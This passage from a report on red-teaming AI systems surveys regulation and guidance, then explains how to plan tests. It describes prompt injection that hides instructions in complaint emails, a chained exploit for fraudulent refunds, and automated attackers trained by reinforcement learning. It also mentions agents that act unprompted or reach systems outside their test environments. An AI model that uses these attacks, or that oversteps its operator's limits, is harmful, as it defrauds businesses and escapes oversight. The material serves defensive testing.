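Under the second and fourth layers, both a working team and a board committee should follow a problem until the company has dealt with it. But as Mascellino describes the accord, it sets no deadline for a repair, does not call for a retest, and does not require anyone to attack a model.

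The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets them out. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. No date applies to the auditors' work, as Stan points out, so a company could hire an auditor by the deadline and then wait indefinitely for the report.

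Missing a deadline carries no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord also doesn't define who may carry out the assessments or what independence requires. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the accord as encouraging but objects to this omission. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls, or agree a scope so narrow that it excluded the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial ties, published methods and reports that state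 what they left out. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from such rules. The gap is still real, and anyone reading an auditor's report under the accord will have to check these points case by case.

The vice president praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could fill the gap Desai describes, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. Perhaps the best argument for the accord is speed. The companies accepted dated commitments within ten weeks of signing, whereas NIST had not finished its red-teaming guidance when Trump revoked the 2023 order almost fifteen months after it was issued. But the companies' commitments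 still need checking, and under the accord the auditors report to the board of the company they are auditing.

The accord may gain some legal weight indirectly. Also on 3 December, the Department of Justice (2026) issued guidance that prosecutors will use to judge compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI, including the shop. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the memo cites the accord on the need for internal controls. However, the memo creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular testing method. Companies should be prepared to explain to prosecutors what their AI has permission to do, how they track and reduce risks, and how managers learn of incidents.

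Prosecutors may give a company credit for a sound programme even if the programme failed to prevent misconduct. Detecting a problem early enough to repair and report it counts strongly in the company's favour. Instructions to "follow the law" are not enough, so a line in the shop's system prompt forbidding fraudulent refunds would be weak evidence of good controls, and a red-team report with a dated repair and a successful retest would be much better.

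### Two NIST drafts for red teams

In November 2026, NIST published two drafts that a red team could use, although neither is final or compulsory. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), numbered SP 2400-102e2026, came out on 9 November and is open for comment until 18 December. It classifies attacks on AI systems and the mitigations for them, sorting attacks by the stage of a system's life when they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft builds on NIST's earlier taxonomies, including the 2025 edition. NIST (2026) says the new edition concentrates on AI agents and has a separate index of attacks on them.

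A team preparing to test the refund assistant could use that index to pick out the attacks available to a fraudster with an email account. Common names also make findings easier to compare. If two testing firms both report indirect prompt injection, the shop knows they have found the same kind of weakness. But the team cannot use a taxonomy to decide how long to keep attacking or when a repair is good enough. NIST intends the taxonomy as a common language for later standards and practice guides.

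The second draft, SP 2400-801, is about *uplift*, the extent to which AI raises a person's ability to do something. NIST published it on 24 November and is accepting comments until 22 February 2027 (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026; NIST's list of the centre's publications).

Uplift matters because a successful jailbreak does not show how dangerous the output is. If a tester gets a model to explain how to make a poison, the explanation may be wrong, or no better than what a search engine would find. RAND tested uplift in its exercise on planning biological attacks, which had an internet-only control group. Uplift is therefore most relevant to teams that test models for misuse, and less relevant to the shop, whose fraudster wants money from the refund tool and doesn't need the assistant's advice.

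NIST has still not published a full red-team procedure that runs from the threat model to the retest. Besides the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines on misuse and the planning manual based on the ARIA pilot, three other documents each cover part of the work:

- AI 800-2 deals with automated benchmarks. Comments on the draft closed on 31 March 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.
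- AI 800-3 deals with the statistics of evaluating language models.
- AI 200-2, a draft from August 2026, gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains.

A team could build much of a red-teaming procedure from these documents. It might take its threat profiles from the misuse guidelines, its list of attacks from the taxonomy and its statistical methods from AI 800-3, but it would have to work out for itself how to check that a fix works.

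### Red-teaming the controls on AI agents

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, comes closest among US documents to combining attack, repair and retesting. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The practices deal with "control incidents", in which an agent breaks its operator's limits by taking significant actions that nobody told it to take.

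One example is an unauthorised financial transaction. It could be a control incident if the refund assistant started paying customers who had never asked for money. But if it paid a fraudster because of an instruction hidden in an email, the guidance would count the payment as "instructed", because the attacker had asked for it. A team that emulates the fraudster may therefore not learn whether the assistant oversteps its limits unprompted, so the shop may need to test for both kinds of payment.

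NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to red-team their controls before relying on them, using both people and AI systems. They would allow AI attackers only where actions outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems. This restriction follows from their warning that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, because an AI attacker may do the same to the systems around its target. They have not yet given detailed advice on red-teaming for critical systems, which they list as future work.

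After an incident, organisations should verify and strengthen containment before they let the agent resume. This amounts to repairing and retesting, though prompted by an incident rather than a red team's finding. Organisations should also coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Near misses count as evidence of possible weaknesses too.

### The EU's duty of adversarial testing

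Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out adversarial testing. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the main threshold in the US order of 2023. Providers must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and mitigate systemic risks. They must also mitigate those risks, protect the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

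The Act leaves most of the method open. A provider may use its own staff or independent testers, and the Act's Article 55 does not specify how long they should attack, what access they need or whether they must repeat an attack after a fix. Article 55 covers the model, so the shop has no duty under it to test the refund assistant. The model's developer has had to comply since August 2025, or has until August 2027 if the model was on the market before August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duty with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

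Signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but providers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The evaluation methods it lists include red-teaming, benchmarks and uplift studies. Signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone suitable after a proper search.

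The code also goes further on fixing problems. Signatories must test whether their safeguards hold up under deliberate attack, including jailbreaks and retraining meant to remove a model's refusals. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, they must add mitigations or hold back the model, and then assess the risk again. This is close to a compulsory retest, but the new assessment covers the risk as a whole, and testers do not have to repeat every attack that worked. A provider that refuses to sign must still satisfy Article 55 and explain how it does so.

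### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, apply mitigations and use outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must summarise the assessments they made. The law does not require red-team testing, but a developer that promises a test in its framework and fails to run it risks a penalty of up to $1 million. The threat of a penalty may lead companies to promise less.

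New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor might discover that a company had skipped a promised test or failed to fix a problem that testing found.

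### Guides from Japan and Singapore, and the ISO/IEC standard

Japan has a fuller procedure than the United States. The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety*, from Japan's AI Safety Institute, reached version 1.10 in March 2025. It has fifteen steps, from setting up the team to following up on improvements. The testers first work out what could go wrong with a particular system, then turn those risks into attack scenarios and carry them out. They report the results, and the organisation plans improvements. The guide is voluntary and covers systems built on large language models, so the shop could follow it for the refund assistant.

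Singapore's guidance also suits companies that build applications on someone else's model. In May 2025, its Infocomm Media Development Authority opened a consultation on a "starter kit" for testing these applications. The draft covers four risks: false statements, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. Singapore's free toolkit, Project Moonshot, supports benchmarking and red-teaming. Compared with Japan's guide, the starter kit is more a set of recommended tests than a procedure for emulating an adversary.

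The standards bodies ISO and IEC are preparing a document on red teaming as part 7 of ISO/IEC 42119, their series on testing AI. That part was still under development in 2025, when they published the series' overview. Companies can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, but a certificate does not show that anyone has tested the company's systems by attacking them.

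### Duties and advice compared

| Rule or guidance | Who must test | Who may do it | Must findings be fixed? | Is a retest required? | Who is told | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 | Nobody; developers may volunteer models | Federal agencies | No | No | The government | No penalty in the order |
| White House Accord | Six signatories have promised to check their controls | Internal team and external auditor or evaluator | Yes, as a promise | No | A committee of the company's board | No penalty |
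| NIST, NSA and CISA's practices | Nobody; advice to organisations that train or evaluate capable agents | Staff, outside evaluators and AI systems | Advised | Advised before an agent resumes after an incident | After an incident, affected parties, the government and the public | No penalty |
| Department of Justice guidance | Nobody | Anyone | No, but timely repair counts in a company's favour | No | Prosecutors, if they investigate | Weak controls may count against a company that breaks the law |
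| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Own staff or outsiders | Providers must mitigate systemic risks | Not expressly | The AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Providers that sign | Own staff and, with exceptions, independent evaluators | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable | A new risk assessment | The AI Office | The Act's penalties apply to breaches of the Act |
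| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers must assess risks as their own frameworks describe | Own staff or outsiders | As the framework provides | As the framework provides | The public; the state within 15 days of an incident | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York and Illinois laws, from 2027 | Large frontier developers; no set red-team test | Illinois requires independent auditors from 2028 | No general rule for red-team findings | No general rule | In New York, the state within 72 hours of an incident | In New York, up to $1 million for a first violation |
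| Japanese and Singaporean guides | Nobody | Own staff or outsiders | Advised in Japan's guide | Follow-up advised in Japan's guide | The organisation's own managers | No penalty |

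## Planning the test: adversary, scope, access and rules

Official guidance leaves most of the method open, so a red team and its client have to work out the details before the first attack. If they plan badly, even a skilled team can find nothing the client needed to know. They need to agree on which adversary to emulate, what to attack, what access the team gets and who will be on it, and then write rules of engagement.

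### The threat model

*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains the approach of Microsoft's red team, which has tested more than 100 such products. Its threat model divides an attack into five parts: the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. One of its examples is an email assistant, which is similar to the shop's refund assistant. In the shop's case, the actor is a fraudster, and the technique is to hide instructions in a complaint. The weakness is that the model can't reliably tell instructions from data, and the impact is a refund for goods that nobody returned.

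Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft advise starting from the impact and working back to the attacks that could cause it. If the shop worries most about stolen money and leaked customer records, its testers should try every route to either result, including routes that bypass the model. A team that starts from a list of known jailbreaks may spend its time making the assistant swear, which is embarrassing but does the shop little harm. The Microsoft team also recommends trying simple attacks first, since a fraudster has no reason to use a difficult method when an easy one works.

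According to Sinha and colleagues, AI red teams often model the adversary badly. Some overlook easier ways for an attacker to reach the same goal, or imagine attackers without evidence that anyone behaves that way. They recommend building attacker profiles from reports of real attacks and the system's own records, and updating them often. The shop already has such evidence in its disputed refunds. Sinha and colleagues still see a place for speculative threat models, especially in research. That seems right for AI agents, because an attack that nobody has tried yet leaves no records.

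### How capable an attacker?

Security specialists can describe an attacker's resources using five tiers of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. RAND introduced the tiers in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which covers protecting the numbers a model learns in training. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies them to the theft of AI developers' technical know-how. The figures below are approximate upper limits for a single operation.

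| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure but no access; an insider has access but far fewer resources | Criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
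| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as intercepted communications | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

The shop's fraudster belongs in OC1. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that attackers in every tier, even OC1, could exploit exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and employees who can be deceived. Such attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The experts were judging attacks on AI developers, but an online shop can make the same mistakes.

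A tier is only part of a threat model. The OC3 tier includes both insiders, such as a clerk who approves refunds, and criminal groups with a million dollars, because RAND's researchers found that defending against the two takes similar investment. The clerk and the criminals would attack in very different ways, so testers need to know which to emulate.

The tiers fit even less well when the adversary is the AI system itself, because it has no budget in dollars. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) lists four kinds of attacker that might tamper with a model: states, insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI agents. For an agent, the threat model should describe its permissions, the information it can read and the systems it can reach.

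### Why vague specifications are a problem

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts for *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), an agenda for AI security. Participants ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming as the second most cost-effective priority. Companies can buy tests that emulate OC3 and some OC4 attackers, often at a high price. But no commercial service can fully simulate OC5, so an ordinary red-team report gives an AI developer little assurance against the best-resourced states.

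Gekker and colleagues suggest making up part of the difference between a red team and a state by giving the team access it would otherwise need years to obtain. A team emulating a state could start with an employee's credentials, entry to buildings, full knowledge of the system, and the network access that a state might gain through a previously unknown software flaw. RAND's 2024 recommendations for defence against OC3 attackers already included some of this. They called for an elite external team with substantial funding and access to design and code, and for tests of insider threats. Banerjee and Aarne propose that US intelligence teams test the security of AI infrastructure while private companies try to poison frontier models by planting training data that makes them misbehave. The intelligence teams would add scarce expertise, but developers would have to show their weaknesses to agencies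 that also break into computers.

Gekker and colleagues warn that vague guidance would let a company give its testers too little money and time, impose unrealistic restrictions, and still claim to comply. They want specifications to state how many person-years of expert work a test needs, what it should cost, which aggressive methods the team may use, and when repairs are due. They accept that companies may reject rules that are too rigid. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming to AI developers, and they disclose that their recommendations could expand its market, which is a reason to be careful about how much testing they recommend. Their argument against vagueness doesn't depend on that interest, since a client who buys two days of testing against an unspecified attacker can hardly tell what the result means.

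In 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* argued that presenting loosely defined red-teaming as a cure for every AI risk "verges on security theater", measures that reassure people without making them safer. For the paper, Michael Feffer and four colleagues examined six exercises, the research literature and comments sent to NIST. They accepted that red-teaming could be useful and that companies might do better work in private. They were criticizing public claims that no one could check, and the criticism still applies to any test announcement that leaves out the threat model.

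### The model or the whole system

Testing the model alone is cheaper and easier to repeat, and one test can benefit every company that rents the model. This approach suits questions about misuse, such as whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

A model-only test can miss what happens when a system acts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that answers politely while sending private data out through one of its tools. Testers who judged only its text would pass it. Bullwinkel and colleagues also favour looking at the whole system.

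A whole-system test takes more work, and it can be harder to trace a failure to its cause. It can also harm real people if the testers use the live system. A copy filled with invented customers avoids most of that danger but may differ from the original in important ways, such as lacking the payment company's fraud filter. The shop can do most of the test on a copy and finish with a few controlled attempts on the live system.

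The scope also has to respect other owners' rights. The shop can authorise attacks on its refund tool but not on the model developer's servers, and it may need the developer's permission before anyone tries to jailbreak the rented model. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) left out several companies' closed models because the companies did not reply to requests for permission to attack them.

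### How much access to give

Testers given only the public interface have the same access as an outside attacker, so if they break in, nobody can object that they had unfair help. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because a real attacker might have kept trying for longer.

Testers can use a model with its safeguards removed to find out what it could do for a criminal if every safeguard failed. This helps a developer decide how strong the safeguards must be, but it doesn't measure how hard they are to get past. In the exercises that *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* examined, most teams worked through an ordinary programming interface, though some experts got versions without the safeguards.

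Testers can attack a model most thoroughly when they have access to its weights and internals, because they can calculate which changes to an input will produce the output they want, or retrain the model to stop refusing. Every attacker has this access to a model that anyone can download. If the model is closed, testers with this access emulate a thief or an insider, and the developer must trust them with its most valuable asset.

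The client can combine levels of access. Testers can begin with an outsider's access and get more information when they stop making progress, as long as they record what access each finding needed. A flaw that lets someone obtain a refund by email alone is more urgent than one that requires a copy of the source code.

### Team and budget

A company's own staff know the system, can start quickly and can repeat the test after every change. But they may share its builders' assumptions and may hesitate to embarrass colleagues. Contractors bring an outside view and experience from other clients, but they need time to learn the system and depend on the client for payment.

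Bullwinkel and colleagues stress that the team also needs domain experts where security testers can't judge the output. Members of the public bring languages, habits and ideas that a small team lacks, but someone has to check what they submit. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* describes a public event where judges worked nonstop through a weekend to assess the reports by hand. Automated tools can add many more attempts, but CSET points out that they cannot determine which failures a team should look for.

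Budgets vary just as widely. The exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. Others ended after a fixed number of attempts, or when further attempts found nothing new. A fixed period makes costs predictable, but the client learns more about what is left if testing continues until it stops producing new findings. An OC3 attack takes several months, so a team emulating one in two weeks or less needs extra access to compensate for the shorter time.

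The testers also need more time than one fraudster has, because hundreds of fraudsters may each spend an evening on the shop's assistant, and only one of them has to succeed.

### What to tell the testers

The wording of the instructions also affects what a team finds. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and attack methods and identified thirteen ways in which the instructions and surrounding arrangements differed, including time limits, examples and definitions of harm. They then had a language model rewrite the instructions from five real exercises for three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks for each version and tried them on five models, making 22,500 attempts. Another model judged the responses, of which 20,812 were usable.

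| Instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Name only a broad kind of harm | 18.3% |
| Name a narrower kind | 16.1% |
| Name one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Include examples | 21.7% |
| Have no examples | 14.4% |
| Define harm | 15.1% |
| Do not define harm | 18.7% |

The best level of detail depended on the kind of harm. Specific requests about physical harm triggered refusals in a heavily guarded model, while broad ones more often got through. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best. Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under test, which shifted them by about 1.31.

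The results for examples and definitions are weaker evidence than those for the level of detail. Some of the five original exercises had examples and others did not, but Feffer and colleagues did not add or remove any themselves, so another difference between the exercises might explain the gap. The attackers were also AI models, and people may respond differently to instructions. Still, a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what instructions the attackers received. If a team reports few problems of some kind, a reader needs to know whether anyone asked it to look for them.

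### What AI and cyber red teams leave out

Sinha and colleagues draw on a systematic review that compared the stages of a test covered in 99 papers on AI red-teaming with those covered in 69 papers on cyber red-teaming. None of the AI papers reported planning, scanning for weak points, analysing vulnerabilities or exploiting ordinary software. All of them reported exploiting an AI component, which none of the cyber papers did. The cyber papers covered more stages overall.

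The review measured what people publish, which may differ from what they do. Researchers who publish a new jailbreak often have no client to agree a scope with, and Microsoft's account shows that at least one company plans its AI tests carefully. Still, a newcomer who read only the AI papers would learn a lot about attacking models and almost nothing about planning a test, while the cyber papers alone would not teach them how to attack a model.

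Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red-teaming should be a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming. Cyber teams already have rules of engagement, threat modelling methods, shared tools and disclosure procedures, and extending these should be faster and cheaper than creating new ones. Cyber red-teaming has already adapted to the internet, cloud computing and connected devices. CISA's article on AI red teaming similarly argued for using existing software testing methods.

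Others want AI to have its own institutions, such as separate centres for coordinating the disclosure of AI flaws and separate bug bounties with different rules. They worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on AI while it is changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers ignore the division between AI and cybersecurity and target the weakest layer.

That reply is convincing for the refund assistant, since the same fraudster could trick the model or exploit the refund tool. It is less convincing for cruel replies to a distressed customer, where there may be no attacker. It also doesn't settle who should receive reports of flaws, because one team can test the whole system and still report different problems to different bodies. A mixed team is the practical choice for a test, and Majumdar and colleagues also recommend one.

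### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement protect both sides. Testers get written permission for acts that could otherwise be crimes, although legal protection for outsiders without a contract is a separate problem. The client gets limits on the damage and a promise of usable evidence. The rules should cover:

- the goal, the threat model and what counts as success
- the systems, accounts and dates in scope, and anything that is off limits
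- the methods the team may use, including whether it may deceive staff, run malicious code or enter buildings
- who knows about the test, since keeping it from the defenders shows whether they would notice a real attack
- how the team stores and deletes personal data and dangerous outputs
- who can stop the test, how, and in what circumstances
- what evidence the team must deliver, and who is responsible for repairs
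- who will inform other affected companies, and when the team may publish

AI agents under test have reached systems outside their test environments, so the client must set network limits and a stop procedure before any agent runs. The same precautions should apply to an agent the red team uses as an attacker.

Sinha and colleagues describe the rules as duties for both the red team and the client. The team stays within the agreed limits and explains how serious each weakness is. The client works with the team on mitigations, allows publication after a grace period and keeps the team informed about disclosure. Without duties of its own, the client could accept a report of serious weaknesses and do nothing about them.

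The rules should also cover the testers' welfare. Sinha and colleagues recommend limiting exposure to disturbing material and providing recovery services, and Bullwinkel and colleagues also raise testers' mental health as a concern. Automated testing still exposes people to such material, because someone has to read the results. When Feffer and colleagues checked the output of their automated attacks, they had to read about murder, abuse and self-harm. A client could limit the hours spent on such material, let testers refuse a subject without giving a reason, and pay for counselling.

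### A plan for the refund assistant

The plan below is for a small test by an outside team, and its figures are only an example. The testers work mostly on a copy of the system and get inside information halfway through. The final report sorts its responses into immediate mitigations, structural changes and accepted risks, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests. The plan leaves out discrimination and cruel replies, which need a separate test with different experts. It also gives the shop no assurance against a criminal group with months to work.

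| Decision | Plan |
|---|---|
| Question | Can an outsider get a refund they are not owed, or see another customer's data? |
| Main adversary | A fraudster in OC1 with an email account, a few days, up to $1,000 and no inside knowledge |
| Second adversary | A former employee who knows the refund limits but no longer has an account |
| Success | The shop pays an undue refund into the test account, or the assistant reveals an invented customer's record |
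| In scope | The model as the shop uses it, system prompt, mailbox, order database, refund tool, filters, and the clerk who approves large refunds |
| Off limits | Real customers, the payment company and the model developer's servers |
| Environment | Eight days on a copy with invented customers, then two days on the live system with a low cap on payments, which can go only to the test account |
| Access | Email and chat for four days; then the system prompt, tool code and logs as well. No access to the model's weights |
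| Team | Two contractors, one experienced with language models and one with web security, helped by the shop's fraud analyst |
| Budget | Ten working days for each contractor and a fixed allowance for automated attempts |
| Permitted methods | False claims, planted instructions, other test customers' order numbers, and automated variations on emails |
| Forbidden methods | Overloading the system, using real personal data, threatening staff, or phoning the clerk without a manager's approval |
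| Who knows | The head of customer service and an engineer on call. The clerk knows that tests happen but not when |
| Network limits | The copy can reach only the model developer's interface and the test mailboxes |
| Stop procedure | Any tester or the engineer can halt the test by disabling the refund tool and the assistant's credentials. They must do so if money goes to the wrong account, real customer data appears, or an agent tries to reach an unapproved address |
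| Testers' welfare | Testers can pass disturbing material to a colleague or decline it, and the shop pays for counselling if they need it |
| Records | The instructions given to testers, and for every attempt the time, input, system version, level of access and result |
| After the test | The head of engineering assigns someone to each finding, and the shop reserves two of the contractors' days for a retest before the work starts |

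## Finding weaknesses: experts, automated attackers and public competitions

Red teams look for weaknesses in three main ways: experts attack by hand, a program writes and improves attacks, or organisers offer the public prizes for breaking a system. Experts are good at noticing weaknesses that nobody had thought to list. Automated attackers now outperform people on some well-defined tasks, but they tend to repeat whatever worked first. Competitions collect attempts from hundreds of people and can compare many models at once.

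### How experts work

An expert usually starts by exploring the refund assistant as a customer would, noting what it can do, what it refuses and what its replies reveal about the system behind it. Microsoft's red team plays ordinary users as well as attackers, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, because people also run into failures by accident. Exploration can turn up problems that no one was looking for. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) reports that testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's own voice. A benchmark written beforehand would probably have missed this.

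The tester then forms a hypothesis, such as "the assistant accepts any order number it reads", and looks for a quick experiment that could disprove it. If the experiment doesn't disprove it, the tester varies the attack by rewording it, translating it or moving it from the email into an attachment. Changing one thing at a time is slow, but it lets the tester tell whether the weakness is in the model, the refund tool or the connection between them.

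Finally, the tester tries to combine small weaknesses into one harmful result. In the shop's system, a tester might find these four:

1. Order numbers run in sequence, so a customer who has one can guess others.
2. The refund tool does not check who placed an order.
3. The assistant normally asks for the name on the order, but an instruction hidden in a complaint sometimes makes it skip the question.
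4. Refunds above $50 go to the clerk, but nothing limits how many smaller ones the tool pays in a day.

Together, the four weaknesses let the tester send one complaint that makes the assistant pay a series of $45 refunds for other test customers' orders into the test account, without the clerk seeing any of them. Two of the weaknesses could seem harmless on their own, since sequential order numbers are common and the $50 limit looks prudent. The tester should record each weakness separately as well as how they combine, because the shop may be able to stop the whole attack by fixing just one.

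Manual red-teaming is expensive and hard to repeat. Srivastava and colleagues describe it as too slow for frequent tests and warn that people overlook some routes. A second, equally skilled team might explore in another direction and never find this chain.

### How automated attackers work

An automated attacker works in a loop:

1. The testers give an attacking model a goal, a description of the target, and a place to put its attack, such as the body of an email.
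2. The attacking model writes an attack.
3. The target responds, perhaps by using its tools.
4. A program or a judging model scores the result. A program can check whether money moved. Deciding whether an answer is dangerous usually takes a judging model, which makes mistakes of its own.
5. The attacking model receives the score, often with a record of what the target did, and tries again.

The attacker can improve by search or by reinforcement learning. In a search, the attacking model stays the same and only the attack changes. One method rewrites each attack in several ways and drops the lowest-scoring versions. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports tests on agents that manage customer relations, a job close to the refund assistant's. The attack success rate rose from about 37% in the first round to over 85% within three rounds and nearly 100% after ten.

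Attackers succeed more often when they can learn from earlier attempts. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, found that an attacker that saw the result of each attempt before making the next succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, found that the target itself gave the most useful diagnosis of a failed attack, but a separate model was better at writing the next attack. Attacks that divided the work this way succeeded 63.2% of the time across four kinds of task, much more often than attacks from the methods used for comparison.

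Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model itself, rewarding successful attacks so that it becomes more likely to write similar ones. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, its automated red-teamer, this way, starting from GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues describe a typical exercise, in which a defending model works on a task such as reading emails. GPT-Red is allowed to change one thing that an outsider could plausibly control, such as the text of one email. It tries different versions on the defender and submits the best one. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and these earn no reward. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes the original task. Both models then train on the results, so each faces a stronger opponent over time. OpenAI also uses the attacks to train its products to resist them.

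### Why automated attackers repeat themselves

The reward explains much of the repetition. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), an attacking model wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. An attack earned 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. Training then weighted each attack by its *advantage*, which compares it with the other attacks for the same request:

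advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If four of the 16 succeed, the average is 0.25. Each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training makes the text of the four successes more likely and that of the other twelve less likely. The formula gives a copy of an old trick as much credit as a new one, and the copy is more likely to work.

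Tava found that, from the first round onwards, successful attacks were more alike than attacks overall. Attacks that most resembled earlier successes also worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that most resembled earlier failures. After twelve rounds against a defender that never changed, the attacks were about half as varied as at the start. Against a defender that was also learning, they kept 89% of their variety over the same period but still narrowed later. Tava ran each version of the experiment only once, so the size of the difference between the two defenders is uncertain.

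One remedy is to reward the attacking model for variety as well as success. OpenAI tried this in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) by multiplying several scores, including success and variety, so that an attack had to do reasonably well on all of them. The model could raise its variety score by adding arbitrary text, so the researchers also penalised long attacks. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that a variety reward helped in some training runs, while others collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

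A deeper problem is that many of these rewards measure differences in wording. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, that had such safeguards against repetition. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could satisfy its variety reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Against one small model, PISmith collected 7,132 successful attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282, but both soon found few new strategies. Training on the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of four comparisons, though each comparison used only 40 test tasks, as Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*.

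He and colleagues therefore reward new strategies. In their system, PIPETTE, a language model describes how each successful attack redirects the target, and a program builds a dictionary of strategies from the descriptions. Another model then rates, from 0 to 1, how fully the dictionary explains a new attack. The extra reward is:

strategy reward = success × (1 − how fully the dictionary explains the attack)

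Success is scored as 1 or 0, so a new trick that fails earns nothing, while a reworded old trick earns almost nothing even if it works. PIPETTE's dictionary eventually scored about 0.60 at explaining a set of unseen attacks on the same small model, compared with about 0.20 for RL-Hammer's. This is encouraging, although PIPETTE was trained on the same kind of score.

Testers can also keep an archive of varied attacks and create new ones from them, an approach that *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) builds on. Wallace and colleagues instead trained their attacker against many defenders with different strengths. Early versions that faced a single defender often converged on a narrow class of attacks, while training against many favored attacks aimed at each defender's particular weakness.

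### The Gray Swan competition

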